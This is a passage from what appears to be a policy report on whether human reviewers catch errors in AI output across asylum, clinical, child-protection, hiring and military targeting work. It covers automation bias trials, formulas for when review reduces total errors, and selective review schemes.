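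In armed forces, the pace of work may matter more than the choice of cases. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, argue that tests of targeting software must cover the operators, the chain of command and the speed of operations as well as the model. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. The error rates from simulated conflicts cover only the models, so they cannot show how many of the models' mistakes staff working at that speed would let through.

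A good result at launch also may not last. *Validation is not enough* followed several clinical AI systems at one institution and found that their performance moved away from the validated level even though nobody had changed the models.

### Errors that nobody records

An agency can count an error only if it learns the right answer. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 100 of 1,000 asylum claimants. If 60 of them appeal and 45 win, the agency has a record of 45 wrong refusals and may put its error rate at 4.5%, when the true rate is 10%. If legal aid then becomes scarcer and only half as many appeal, the recorded rate will fall by about half, even though the decisions are no better. A clinic may likewise never hear about a patient it wrongly reassured if she goes to a different hospital, and an air force that doesn't visit the site of a strike may never learn who was there.

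Feedback from staff has similar gaps. Only about 5% of ChatEHR's users rate its answers. They gave a thumbs up to 73% of the rated answers that summarised a patient's history, yet an automated check of sampled summaries found that half contained two or more unsupported claims. Griot reports in *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* that voluntary feedback on another hospital assistant declined between the pilot and routine use. A fall in complaints after launch is therefore poor evidence that a tool has improved.

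To find the missing errors, an agency has to draw cases at random, including those nobody contested, and establish the right answer in each. Brodeur and colleagues did this by reading each patient's chart eight weeks after the visit. For a refused asylum claim, a second official could decide the case again from the full transcript. That would reveal many mistakes, but the agency might still never find out what happened to the people it sent home.

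## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Human reviewers miss many errors, and how many they catch seems to depend heavily on whether they have information about the case beyond the AI's output. In a 2025 simulation, doctors who edited AI-drafted messages to patients let through at least 54 of 80 planted errors. Child protection workers in Pennsylvania, who had the caller's account and the family's records, did better and tended to override a risk score when it was wrong. No public body appears to have published a catch rate for people who review generative AI in live use.

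### How a reviewer comes to miss an error

The caseworker in the invented asylum case first reads in the summary that the claimant went back in 2024 to visit her mother. A vague sentence about the mother in the transcript may then look like confirmation. Psychologists call this anchoring, where a first impression pulls later judgments towards it. Doctors who edit AI drafts show something similar. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* describes research in which cancer doctors' edited replies were closer in content to the model's drafts than to the replies doctors wrote by hand. Bitterman, one of the researchers, called a human in the loop essential but warned that "it isn't a single solution".

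Checking a summary also takes far longer than accepting it. Caseworkers in the Home Office pilot took about 72 minutes to read a transcript without the tool. If 15% of summaries are unfit for use (the share that failed a second check in live use), a caseworker who compares every summary with its full transcript will spend about eight hours reading for each bad summary she finds. Her manager can see those hours but may never learn of the wrong refusal she prevented.

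Shorter texts also take time to correct. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit one AI-drafted clinical note. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study that drew on 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors. The researchers concluded that doctors may need longer to fix a draft than to write the reply themselves. Thorough checking can take up all the time a tool saves, so an agency that buys one to save time gives its staff a reason to check less.

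Even a caseworker who checks every line of the summary can miss an omission, because no line points her to the missing clinic.

People are also more likely to miss something when it is rare. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) tested this by having volunteers look for a target object in cluttered images, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Reading a summary is a different task, so the exact numbers won't carry over. But if the pattern does, reviewers will miss a larger share of a model's errors as the model makes fewer of them.

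### Wrong advice in three cases out of six

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues, reports a trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians who took part had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside ordinary references. Half the physicians, chosen at random, got the recommendations unaltered. The other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

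Three physicians marked the answers without knowing who had received which advice. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

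These averages understate the harm from flawed advice, because half the cases in the second group had sound advice. If those physicians did as well as the others on the cases with sound advice, they averaged only about 62% on the cases with flawed advice, on either measure. The drop was probably even larger among those who read the flawed advice, since only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

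Twenty hours of training did not protect these doctors from the AI's errors, though the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. It also had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether a tool that is sometimes wrong is worse than no tool. Half the cases contained an error, far more than a doctor would meet with a current model. That could bias the result in either direction. A doctor who spots one error may grow suspicious of the rest, while one who meets an error only once a month may have stopped looking.

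### A traffic light for doubtful advice

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, the same group (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested two cues meant to reduce automation bias. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted clinically significant errors in three. The control group saw only the recommendations, while the other group also saw the cues. The first cue reported ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, to set realistic expectations. The second gave each recommendation an accuracy rating and a coloured light, calculated by averaging the judgments of three language models from different families.

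Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is a worthwhile gain from a cheap intervention, but the interval includes effects too small to matter much. The trials used different models, and the second had no group with error-free advice, so the results do not show that the cues repair half of the 14-point drop that bad advice caused in the first trial. The second trial also did not separate the effects of the two cues.

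The coloured light can help only when the other models detect the error. They may detect an error that a researcher wrote into the advice more easily than one that a model made itself, because models often share blind spots, as they did in *Humanity's First Exam*. A panel that shared the mistake would show a green light on a wrong answer, which would encourage reviewers to stop checking.

### Errors that doctors sent to patients

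Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports on a study, published in 2025, in which 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to invented patients. Four drafts contained a significant error. One had a typo in a medication name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

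Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and 15 missed the child's emergency. The doctors therefore missed at least 54 of 80 chances to catch an error, a catch rate of at most 33%. Only one doctor corrected all four errors.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the doctors must have edited each faulty draft and left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as proof of review would have counted those drafts as reviewed. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts but almost always edited those they did use.

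The doctors' opinion of the tool was not a reliable guide either. After the exercise, 90% said they trusted its performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe. The researchers suggest that a run of good drafts had made the doctors less vigilant. That is plausible, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no significant error, but the study did not test it by varying the number of errors. The patients were also fictional, and a doctor who knows that a child has diabetes would read a message about vomiting differently.

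Reviewers have done much better elsewhere, possibly because of prior knowledge. *For the record* cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often looks wrong, and a doctor who dictated the note knows what she said. Someone reviewing a fluent summary of another person's interview has neither of these advantages.

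### Good advice that people reject

A reviewer who distrusts everything will catch more errors, but will also throw away good output. In 2024, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without GPT-4 (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*). The median scores were 76% with it and 74% without, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. Part of that gap may be due to prompting, since the researchers wrote their prompts carefully and the physicians had to make up their own. But the physicians with access to GPT-4 also got little out of a strong second opinion. The American physicians who worked on the NOHARM cases in 2026 likewise left many of GPT-5.4's good suggestions out of their plans.

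Training may help people accept good advice more than it helps them reject bad advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a 2025 trial with 60 physicians, found that those with a language model scored much higher than those with only conventional resources. These physicians had been trained to use the model, whereas Goh's participants had not. Training is only one possible explanation for the difference in results, because the two trials also used different doctors and cases. A course that teaches people to use a tool well could also teach them to rely on it too much, and the 44 physicians in Qazi's first trial had taken such a course.

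These results fit an older and broader pattern. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding the AI tended to help when people outperformed it, but when the AI outperformed people, adding a person tended to make the result worse, presumably because people could not tell which of their disagreements with it were justified.

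Few of those experiments involved generative AI, and models have improved so much since then that the average is mostly outdated. The point about relative strength holds up better. As models overtake generalist doctors on written cases, a growing share of the answers that doctors override will be correct. Doctors can still contribute, since the physicians in the NOHARM study also had good ideas that the model lacked.

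### Officials and other professionals who oversee an AI

Most experiments on public administration involve predictive scores or simple recommendations, so they test reviewers' habits rather than their ability to find a false sentence in a text. Their results also conflict.

The largest study is *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated by gender, and others from one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness,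 and many wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

Case-by-case review is badly suited to catching this kind of error. Each recommendation to reject a woman may look reasonable by itself, and the bias shows up only when someone compares many decisions. Even 1,400 attentive reviewers would miss it if they judged each case separately, while an auditor could find it by comparing a sample of 500 decisions.

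Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) reached a more encouraging result in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. In three Dutch experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants, people followed a prediction from an algorithm no more closely than the same prediction from a human expert, though they may still have followed both too closely. In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, which the researchers attribute to a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities used an algorithm with discriminatory results to look for fraud in childcare benefits. If so, the civil servants' caution might fade as the scandal is forgotten.

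The best evidence that reviewers catch errors comes from real decisions at a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault as a natural experiment and found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. Staff had not been told which scores were faulty, but they could judge the risk from the call itself and the family's records.

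An asylum caseworker has that kind of independent view only if they read the transcript instead of relying on the summary. No published experiment seems to have measured the difference by giving caseworkers flawed AI summaries and counting how many they catch. The Home Office removed the flawed summaries from its pilot. It could now run such an experiment in training exercises, using old cases and summaries that specialists have rejected, without putting any claimant at risk.

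### Approval times in military targeting

On 16 September 2026, five witnesses discussed military AI before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their warning, based on testimony rather than measurement, that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. The Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre, but none from the armed forces or their suppliers.

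The hearing's record includes one concrete claim about approval time, from a 2024 article by Yuval Abraham in *+972 Magazine* about Lavender, a system that Israel used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. An anonymous intelligence officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and served only as "a stamp of approval". An opinion piece in Responsible Statecraft later retold this as "a few seconds". The Israeli military denied that it let a machine choose targets and said its analysts had to examine each one independently. Lavender is a predictive system, so even a verified figure would describe how officers treat a score, not how they review a language model's text.

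Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, has the opposite interest. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) to a different House panel in May, he presented it as an achievement that targeting timelines had fallen from days to seconds. But the figure covers the whole process of developing a target, and a faster search for targets could in principle leave people more time to check them.

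In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), Wilbanks and Chappell cite the report of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, and infer from this pace that people had less time for review. A single team approving 1,000 targets in sequence would have had 86 seconds for each, while fifty teams working in parallel would have had 72 minutes. The Pentagon has not said how many people approved targets or how many targets they had prepared before the war, so the count alone doesn't show how long people spent reviewing each one. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) also raises concerns about shorter checks and automation bias, as part of a campaign for a moratorium on AI in targeting decisions.

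There is some experimental evidence on national security tasks, but not from soldiers in combat. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human analyst or an AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly averse to its advice, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the more knowledgeable. A short introductory course might therefore leave military operators too reliant on AI. Shoker and Dorsey add that AI companies' own tests don't make up for the lack of combat evidence, because they leave out over-reliance and anchoring among people who work under stress and time pressure within a chain of command. More time helps only if the reviewer has something to check against, so an officer with an hour and the same outdated record of the Minab school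 would still have approved the strike.

### What raises the catch rate

Links from each statement to its source make checking easier. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. When the model explained its answer, people relied on it more, whether it was right or wrong. When it gave sources, they relied less on its wrong answers. A link to the transcript would have let the asylum caseworker check the supposed trip home in seconds, but it would not have led her to the clinic, because the summary left the clinic out. To show caseworkers what a summary leaves out, a designer could highlight the transcript passages it doesn't draw on, though whether caseworkers would read them needs testing.

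Another approach is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, along with two other ways to slow people down, including making them wait for the advice. Among the 199 participants, those who were slowed down accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who got the advice at once with an explanation. However, participants liked these designs least, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking.

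Deciding before seeing the AI's opinion does not always give the best final result. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a custom version of GPT-4 with 70 clinicians diagnosing cases. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and those with conventional references scored 75%. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. Anchoring on mostly good advice does little harm on average, so a trial like this provides little evidence about the rare cases in which the advice is dangerous. Deciding first also means doing the whole job unaided, which removes most of the time saving, so it makes more sense for treatment choices or refusals of asylum than for routine letters.

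Reviewers with fewer cases should catch more errors, though the direct evidence comes from people who read scans without generative AI. Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) asked five radiologists to report abdominal scans at their normal speed and at twice that speed. The rate of major misses rose from 10% at normal speed to about 27% at double speed. The sample is tiny, but the direction of the result is unsurprising, and an agency that raises caseloads because a tool saves time should expect some increase in missed errors.

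Experience also helps to some extent. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans, each with a category that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately assigned some scans the wrong category.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the "AI" was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
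| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups were indistinguishable when the advice was good. An agency that monitored only its everyday results could therefore replace senior reviewers with junior ones and not notice a difference until the system failed.

Because real threats are rare, airports project fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners see. An agency could similarly add known errors to its reviewers' queues, provided it removed them before they reached a real decision. Reviewers would then see errors often enough to expect them. The agency could also measure the share of errors they catch, which no agency in this field seems to know.

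### Loss of skill

All of these remedies depend on reviewers being able to do the task themselves, and that ability may decline with disuse. The best-known evidence concerns image recognition, not generative AI. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. In these examinations, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the software was introduced and 22.4% afterwards.

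The study was observational, so it cannot show whether the software caused the six-point fall. If the software did cause it, a fall that large in a few months would be alarming. But the total number of examinations nearly doubled between the two periods, so tired or hurried doctors could account for some of the drop. The patients examined without AI may also have differed between the periods. Measuring how much skill the doctors lost would require a trial that randomly assigned them to periods with and without the software.

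New staff also risk never acquiring the skill. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practicing mathematics. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chat window did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. The experiment did not test caseworkers, but a trainee who has always started from an AI summary may never learn which details of an interview tend to matter.

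An agency could guard against both risks by having all staff handle a share of cases without the tool. It would lose some of the time the tool saves, but its staff would stay in practice and it would have an up-to-date human baseline.

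## When does review lower the total number of errors?

Review lowers the total number of errors only if reviewers fix more errors than they introduce. When an AI system is wrong in 9% of cases, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct must be more than about 10 times the share of right outputs they wrongly change. When the system is wrong in 1% of cases, it must be more than 99 times as high. If an agency keeps reviewing every output as its system improves, review can therefore start to add more errors than it removes. Sending reviewers only the cases where the system has low confidence avoids most of the work, but it misses the system's high-confidence errors.

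### Counting errors with and without review

Let e be the AI's error rate, c the reviewers' catch rate, w their wrong-override rate and h the human baseline. Reviewers miss a share 1 − c of the AI's errors, and they turn a share w of its correct outputs into wrong ones. The error rate after review is therefore

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)w$$

Suppose an agency handles 10,000 cases, with e = 9%, c = 50%, w = 1% and h = 6%. These values are illustrative, though 9% is the share of summaries that specialists rejected in the Home Office pilot. The AI gets 900 cases wrong and 9,100 right. Reviewers miss 450 of the 900 errors and wrongly change 91 of the 9,100 correct results, leaving 541 errors. Without review there would be 900, and people working alone would make 600.

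### Two thresholds

Review beats unreviewed AI when the error rate after review is below e, which simplifies to

$$e\,c > (1-e)\,w, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{c}{w} > \frac{1-e}{e}$$

The right-hand side is about 10 at a 9% error rate and 99 at 1%. At a 9% error rate, reviewers who spoil more than about 9.9% of correct outputs increase the total number of errors even if they catch every error.

Review beats people working alone when the error rate after review is below h, or

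$$c > 1 - \frac{h-(1-e)w}{e}$$

In the example, c has to exceed about 43%. The table keeps c, w and h as they are and lets the AI improve.

| AI error rate | Errors without review | Errors with review | Errors by people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 900 | 541 | 600 |
| 5% | 500 | 345 | 600 |
| 2% | 200 | 198 | 600 |
| 1% | 100 | 149 | 600 |

When the AI's error rate is below about 2%, these reviewers add more errors than they correct. But as the AI improves, the gap between reviewed AI and people working alone, who make more errors, widens. A more accurate AI therefore weakens both the case for checking every output and the case for not using AI at all, at least if the aim is to minimise errors.

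Few agencies know their wrong-override rate, and 1% may be optimistic. Agweyu and colleagues sampled 1,000 red warnings in Kenya. Experts considered 918 of them sound, and clinicians rejected 232 of the 1,000. Even if clinicians rejected all 82 of the less sound warnings, they must also have rejected at least 150 sound ones, or 16% of the 918. That is far above 1%, although it isn't quite a wrong-override rate, because the AI was checking the clinician and the clinician's own plan may also have been acceptable.

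### When some errors do more harm

The formula counts a misspelled name and a fatal dose as one error each. To compare harm, an agency can weight each side of the first threshold by the average harm per error, s:

$$e\,c\,s_{\text{caught}} > (1-e)\,w\,s_{\text{added}}$$

In the example, reviewers correct 450 errors and add 91. Review therefore reduces the number of errors, but it increases total harm if an added error does more than about five times as much harm as a corrected one. Wu and colleagues' scale for medical advice weights a severe error 24 times as heavily as a mild one, so 19 severe errors added by reviewers would outweigh 450 mild ones corrected.

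Conversely, review can be worthwhile even if it raises the total number of errors. Reviewers with a catch rate of 5% would correct 45 errors and add 91, but the 45 might be dangerous doses and the 91 trivial slips. However, an agency can't assume that its reviewers are better at catching the dangerous errors. In the exercise with AI-drafted messages to patients, 15 of 20 doctors missed the child's diabetic emergency.

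### When errors become rare

The table also assumes that the catch rate stays at 50% as the AI improves. That rate may well fall, as it did in the baggage-screening experiment described earlier.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons of searches for common and rare targets, from 29 publications, to find out why people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change reliably. This reluctance makes people miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms. If the same is true of people who review AI output, c and w will fall together.

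Signal detection theory, the standard model of such decisions, gives a rough estimate of the net effect. Suppose the reviewer in the example judges how suspicious each output looks, and that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong outputs, with a higher average for the wrong ones. If the AI's error rate falls to 1% and she keeps her old standard of proof, 149 errors remain in 10,000 cases, compared with 100 without review. If she raises her standard to the level that minimises total errors, she catches only about 21% of the AI's errors but spoils fewer than one correct output in a thousand, which leaves 88 errors. Her review then removes 12 errors at best, compared with 359 when the AI's error rate was 9%. The higher standard keeps her from adding errors overall, but it leaves very little reason to pay for the review.

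The evidence has limits. Small studies in the pool tended to report larger effects, which can indicate publication bias. People also became more reluctant when they learned after each image whether they had been right, but few reviewers in public agencies get feedback like that.

A small experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggests that people overseeing AI agents quickly become less vigilant. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Adding reviewers does not always help. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), combining more people's judgments usually reduced misses, but not in a condition where targets were rare and individuals already missed more than half of them, because a majority vote misses whatever most voters miss.

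Paying reviewers for accuracy also gets more expensive as the AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes work by Bastani and Cachon on reviewers whose pay depends on the accuracy of the final answers. When the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything earns almost as much as a careful one, so the bonus needed to keep reviewers careful grows in inverse proportion to the AI's error rate. An agency can avoid this problem by planting errors, because it controls how often they appear.

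### When people and the AI make the same mistakes

A reviewer who decides each case afresh can catch an AI error only if she gets that case right herself. In the example, people working alone get 6% of cases wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, they would also be wrong on about 54 of the 900 cases the AI gets wrong, so they could catch up to 94% of its errors. But if all 600 of their mistakes are on cases the AI also gets wrong, they could catch at most 300 of its errors, or 33%, which is below the 43% needed to beat people working alone. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues for measuring how often people and AI fail together, because this cannot be worked out from their separate error rates.

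People can also become overconfident when they and the AI rely on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who has some information of her own and also sees an AI's recommendation. The recommendation helps if the value of the information it adds exceeds the harm from her misusing it. The misuse Amin and colleagues study is correlation neglect, in which people treat the AI's advice as independent of their own information when both rest partly on the same facts. A caseworker who has read a country report and then sees an AI recommendation based on it may count the report as two sources that agree.

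The effect of AI advice depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. When the overlap is small, advice helps even people who misuse it. When it is moderate, advice from a weak AI makes these people's decisions worse, and only a stronger AI improves them. When it is large, giving the person advice is never the best arrangement, and she should decide alone until the AI can do better without her. In all three cases, the AI alone eventually makes the best decisions if systems keep improving and people do not learn to use them better. These results follow from the assumptions of a theoretical model, not from data, and they cover only the quality of decisions, not who should answer for mistakes.

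### When reviewers cannot check everything

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that general-purpose AI can save as much work as promised only if people relax their oversight, because thorough checking can take as long as the work itself. This holds for many summaries, but it overstates the problem for outputs that are quicker to check than to produce, such as a quotation with a link to its source.

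Growth in volume makes the problem worse. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications while better screening halves its error rate. The agency still makes 50% more harmful approvals.

Selective review sends only some cases to a person, usually those in which the AI is uncertain or a mistake would be severe. Suppose the agency in the example has time to check 2,500 of its 10,000 cases. If it picks them at random, about 810 errors remain. If it uses a warning sign to choose 2,500 cases that include 720 of the AI's 900 errors, reviewers catch 360 and introduce 18 new ones, which leaves 558. That is nearly as good as the 541 left by full review, with a quarter as many cases to check. Selective review would leave fewer errors than full review if the extra time per case raised the catch rate from 50% to 53%. The catch rate might well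 rise that much, because errors would be less rare, making up 29% of the reviewers' cases instead of 9%.

AI can also direct reviewers to a specific problem in a case. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated this for American food benefits, where states will have to pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or more. Many states use predictive risk scores to choose files for a second check, but a score does not show where in the file to look. In the simulation, a language model compared the documents with what the caseworker had entered and flagged discrepancies. Using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with these flags.

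That figure depends on assumed accuracy, since nobody had tested such a tool on real files. Chohlas-Wood assumes that the model flags 80% of the errors visible in the documents, that 80% of its flags are real, and that staff spend five minutes on each flag and correct 80% of the real errors. Under these assumptions, staff spend about eight minutes per corrected error. The advantage held across a wide range of other assumptions. But the model can't flag income from a job that the applicant never mentioned, and the simulated reviewers don't search flagged files for anything else.

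### Learning when to defer

Research on "learning to defer" turns the choice of cases into a calculation. As *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) explains, an additional model, the rejector, learns whether to use the AI's answer in a given case or pass the case to an expert. It aims to minimise the total cost of errors and of experts' time. In its simplest form, the rule is to pass a case on when

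$$s\,(p_{\text{AI}} - p_{\text{person}}) > k$$

where the two probabilities are the chances that the AI and the person would get this case wrong, s is the harm a mistake would do, and k is the cost of the person's time. A small advantage for the person is enough when a mistake could kill someone. When the case is equally hard for both, passing it on gains nothing. The rejector can also decide whether to show the expert the AI's advice.

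People may not do better than an AI on the cases it is unsure about, though many systems pass them those cases on the assumption that they will. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the questions the model got right, but by only 5 points on those it got wrong, a gain that could have been due to chance.

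An AI can mislead reviewers even by declining to make a prediction. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025), clinicians were right 66% of the time without AI, 56% when they saw inaccurate AI predictions, and 64% when the AI withheld those predictions. But clinicians who knew that the AI had abstained missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than those with no AI input, perhaps because they took the abstention as a sign that nothing was wrong.

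The agency also has to decide how confident the system must be to release an answer without review. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, had experts mark a pilot sample and accepted a confidence threshold only if the marks gave statistical evidence that fewer than 5% of released answers would be wrong. On questions about financial reports, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2% as the experts marked more answers, and about 1.2% of those released were wrong. Simpler rules based on consistently high scores either exceeded the 5% limit or released at most 1.3% of answers.

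### A test on hospital cases

In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) tested selective review on 551 cases from American hospital records, covering seven acute conditions. An AI agent questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests and gave a diagnosis. The researchers ran each case five times and measured how closely the five diagnoses agreed. If agreement reached 0.90 on a scale up to 1, the agent's diagnosis stood; otherwise, the case would go to a clinician.

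| Route | Diagnosis right | Diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Released without review (272 cases) | 269 | 3 |
| Sent to a clinician (279 cases) | 230 | 49 |

The rule released about half the cases and sent 49 of the 52 errors to review. No clinicians reviewed these cases, so the study does not show how many of the 49 errors they would have corrected. With the catch and wrong-override rates from the worked example, about 30 errors would remain, compared with 31 if clinicians had checked all 551 cases. Selective review would therefore do as well as full review with half the work, although the agent needs about five times as much computing. Seven errors got through with three runs per case, and one with ten.

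A system's average accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems with accuracies only 0.3 points apart. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's.

### Confident and wrong

Zhang and colleagues also tried their rule on harder cases from published medical reports. At its most accurate setting, it released 32% of the cases, and about one in ten of those was wrong. Some of these errors were disputes over which diagnosis the benchmark should accept. In others, the agent kept returning to a familiar illness. For example, it diagnosed multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in a patient with high calcium who actually had an overactive parathyroid gland.

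Missing evidence doesn't always make a model less confident. When Zhang and colleagues withheld the patient's history in the hospital cases, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. Agreement between runs also fell sharply, but the probabilities the model gave its diagnoses barely changed, and for pneumonia they rose even though accuracy fell.

Agreement also failed to catch some errors in a follow-up on liver cancer. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a small model diagnose 181 patients. The same model then scored whether each file held enough evidence for a diagnosis, without access to the diagnosis it had given. The half of the cases with the highest scores would skip review. With complete records, 98.9% of those diagnoses were right. Accuracy fell to 94.5% without the radiologists'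 written conclusions and to 84.6% without any imaging reports, which meant 14 unreviewed errors in 91 patients instead of 1. Five repeat runs did not expose all of these errors, because several patients got the same wrong diagnosis each time.

As a safeguard, Qiu and colleagues propose testing the AI on local cases before launch. The hospital may release diagnoses without review only if it can be reasonably sure that at least 95% of them are right. When key evidence was missing, this test sent every case to clinicians in at least 98.5% of simulated trials. But it would not protect a hospital that tests on complete records and later receives incomplete ones, so they also call for monitoring after launch. They recommend hiding the AI's diagnosis from reviewers by default, so that a wrong answer doesn't influence the reviewers' judgment.

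A similar rule could miss the error in the hypothetical asylum summary. If the model left out the burns clinic in all five runs, the summaries would agree and the case would skip review. An agency that uses selective review therefore also has to check a random share of the high-confidence outputs. It can also send the most serious cases, such as every proposed refusal of asylum, to a person whatever the confidence level.

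## What review do governments require, and do agencies carry it out?

Rules in the European Union, Britain and the United States call for human involvement in many high-stakes decisions, but none requires an agency to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Most apply to systems that make or recommend decisions, so a tool that only summarises evidence may not be covered. Agencies can also fall short of the rules. In June 2026 an inspector general reported that staff at the US Department of Veterans Affairs were drafting patient notes with two chat tools that lacked the safeguards the department applied to its dedicated note-taking tool.

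### Five rules and what triggers them

| Rule | What triggers it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A system that counts as high-risk | Starts on 2 December 2027 for uses such as asylum and benefits |
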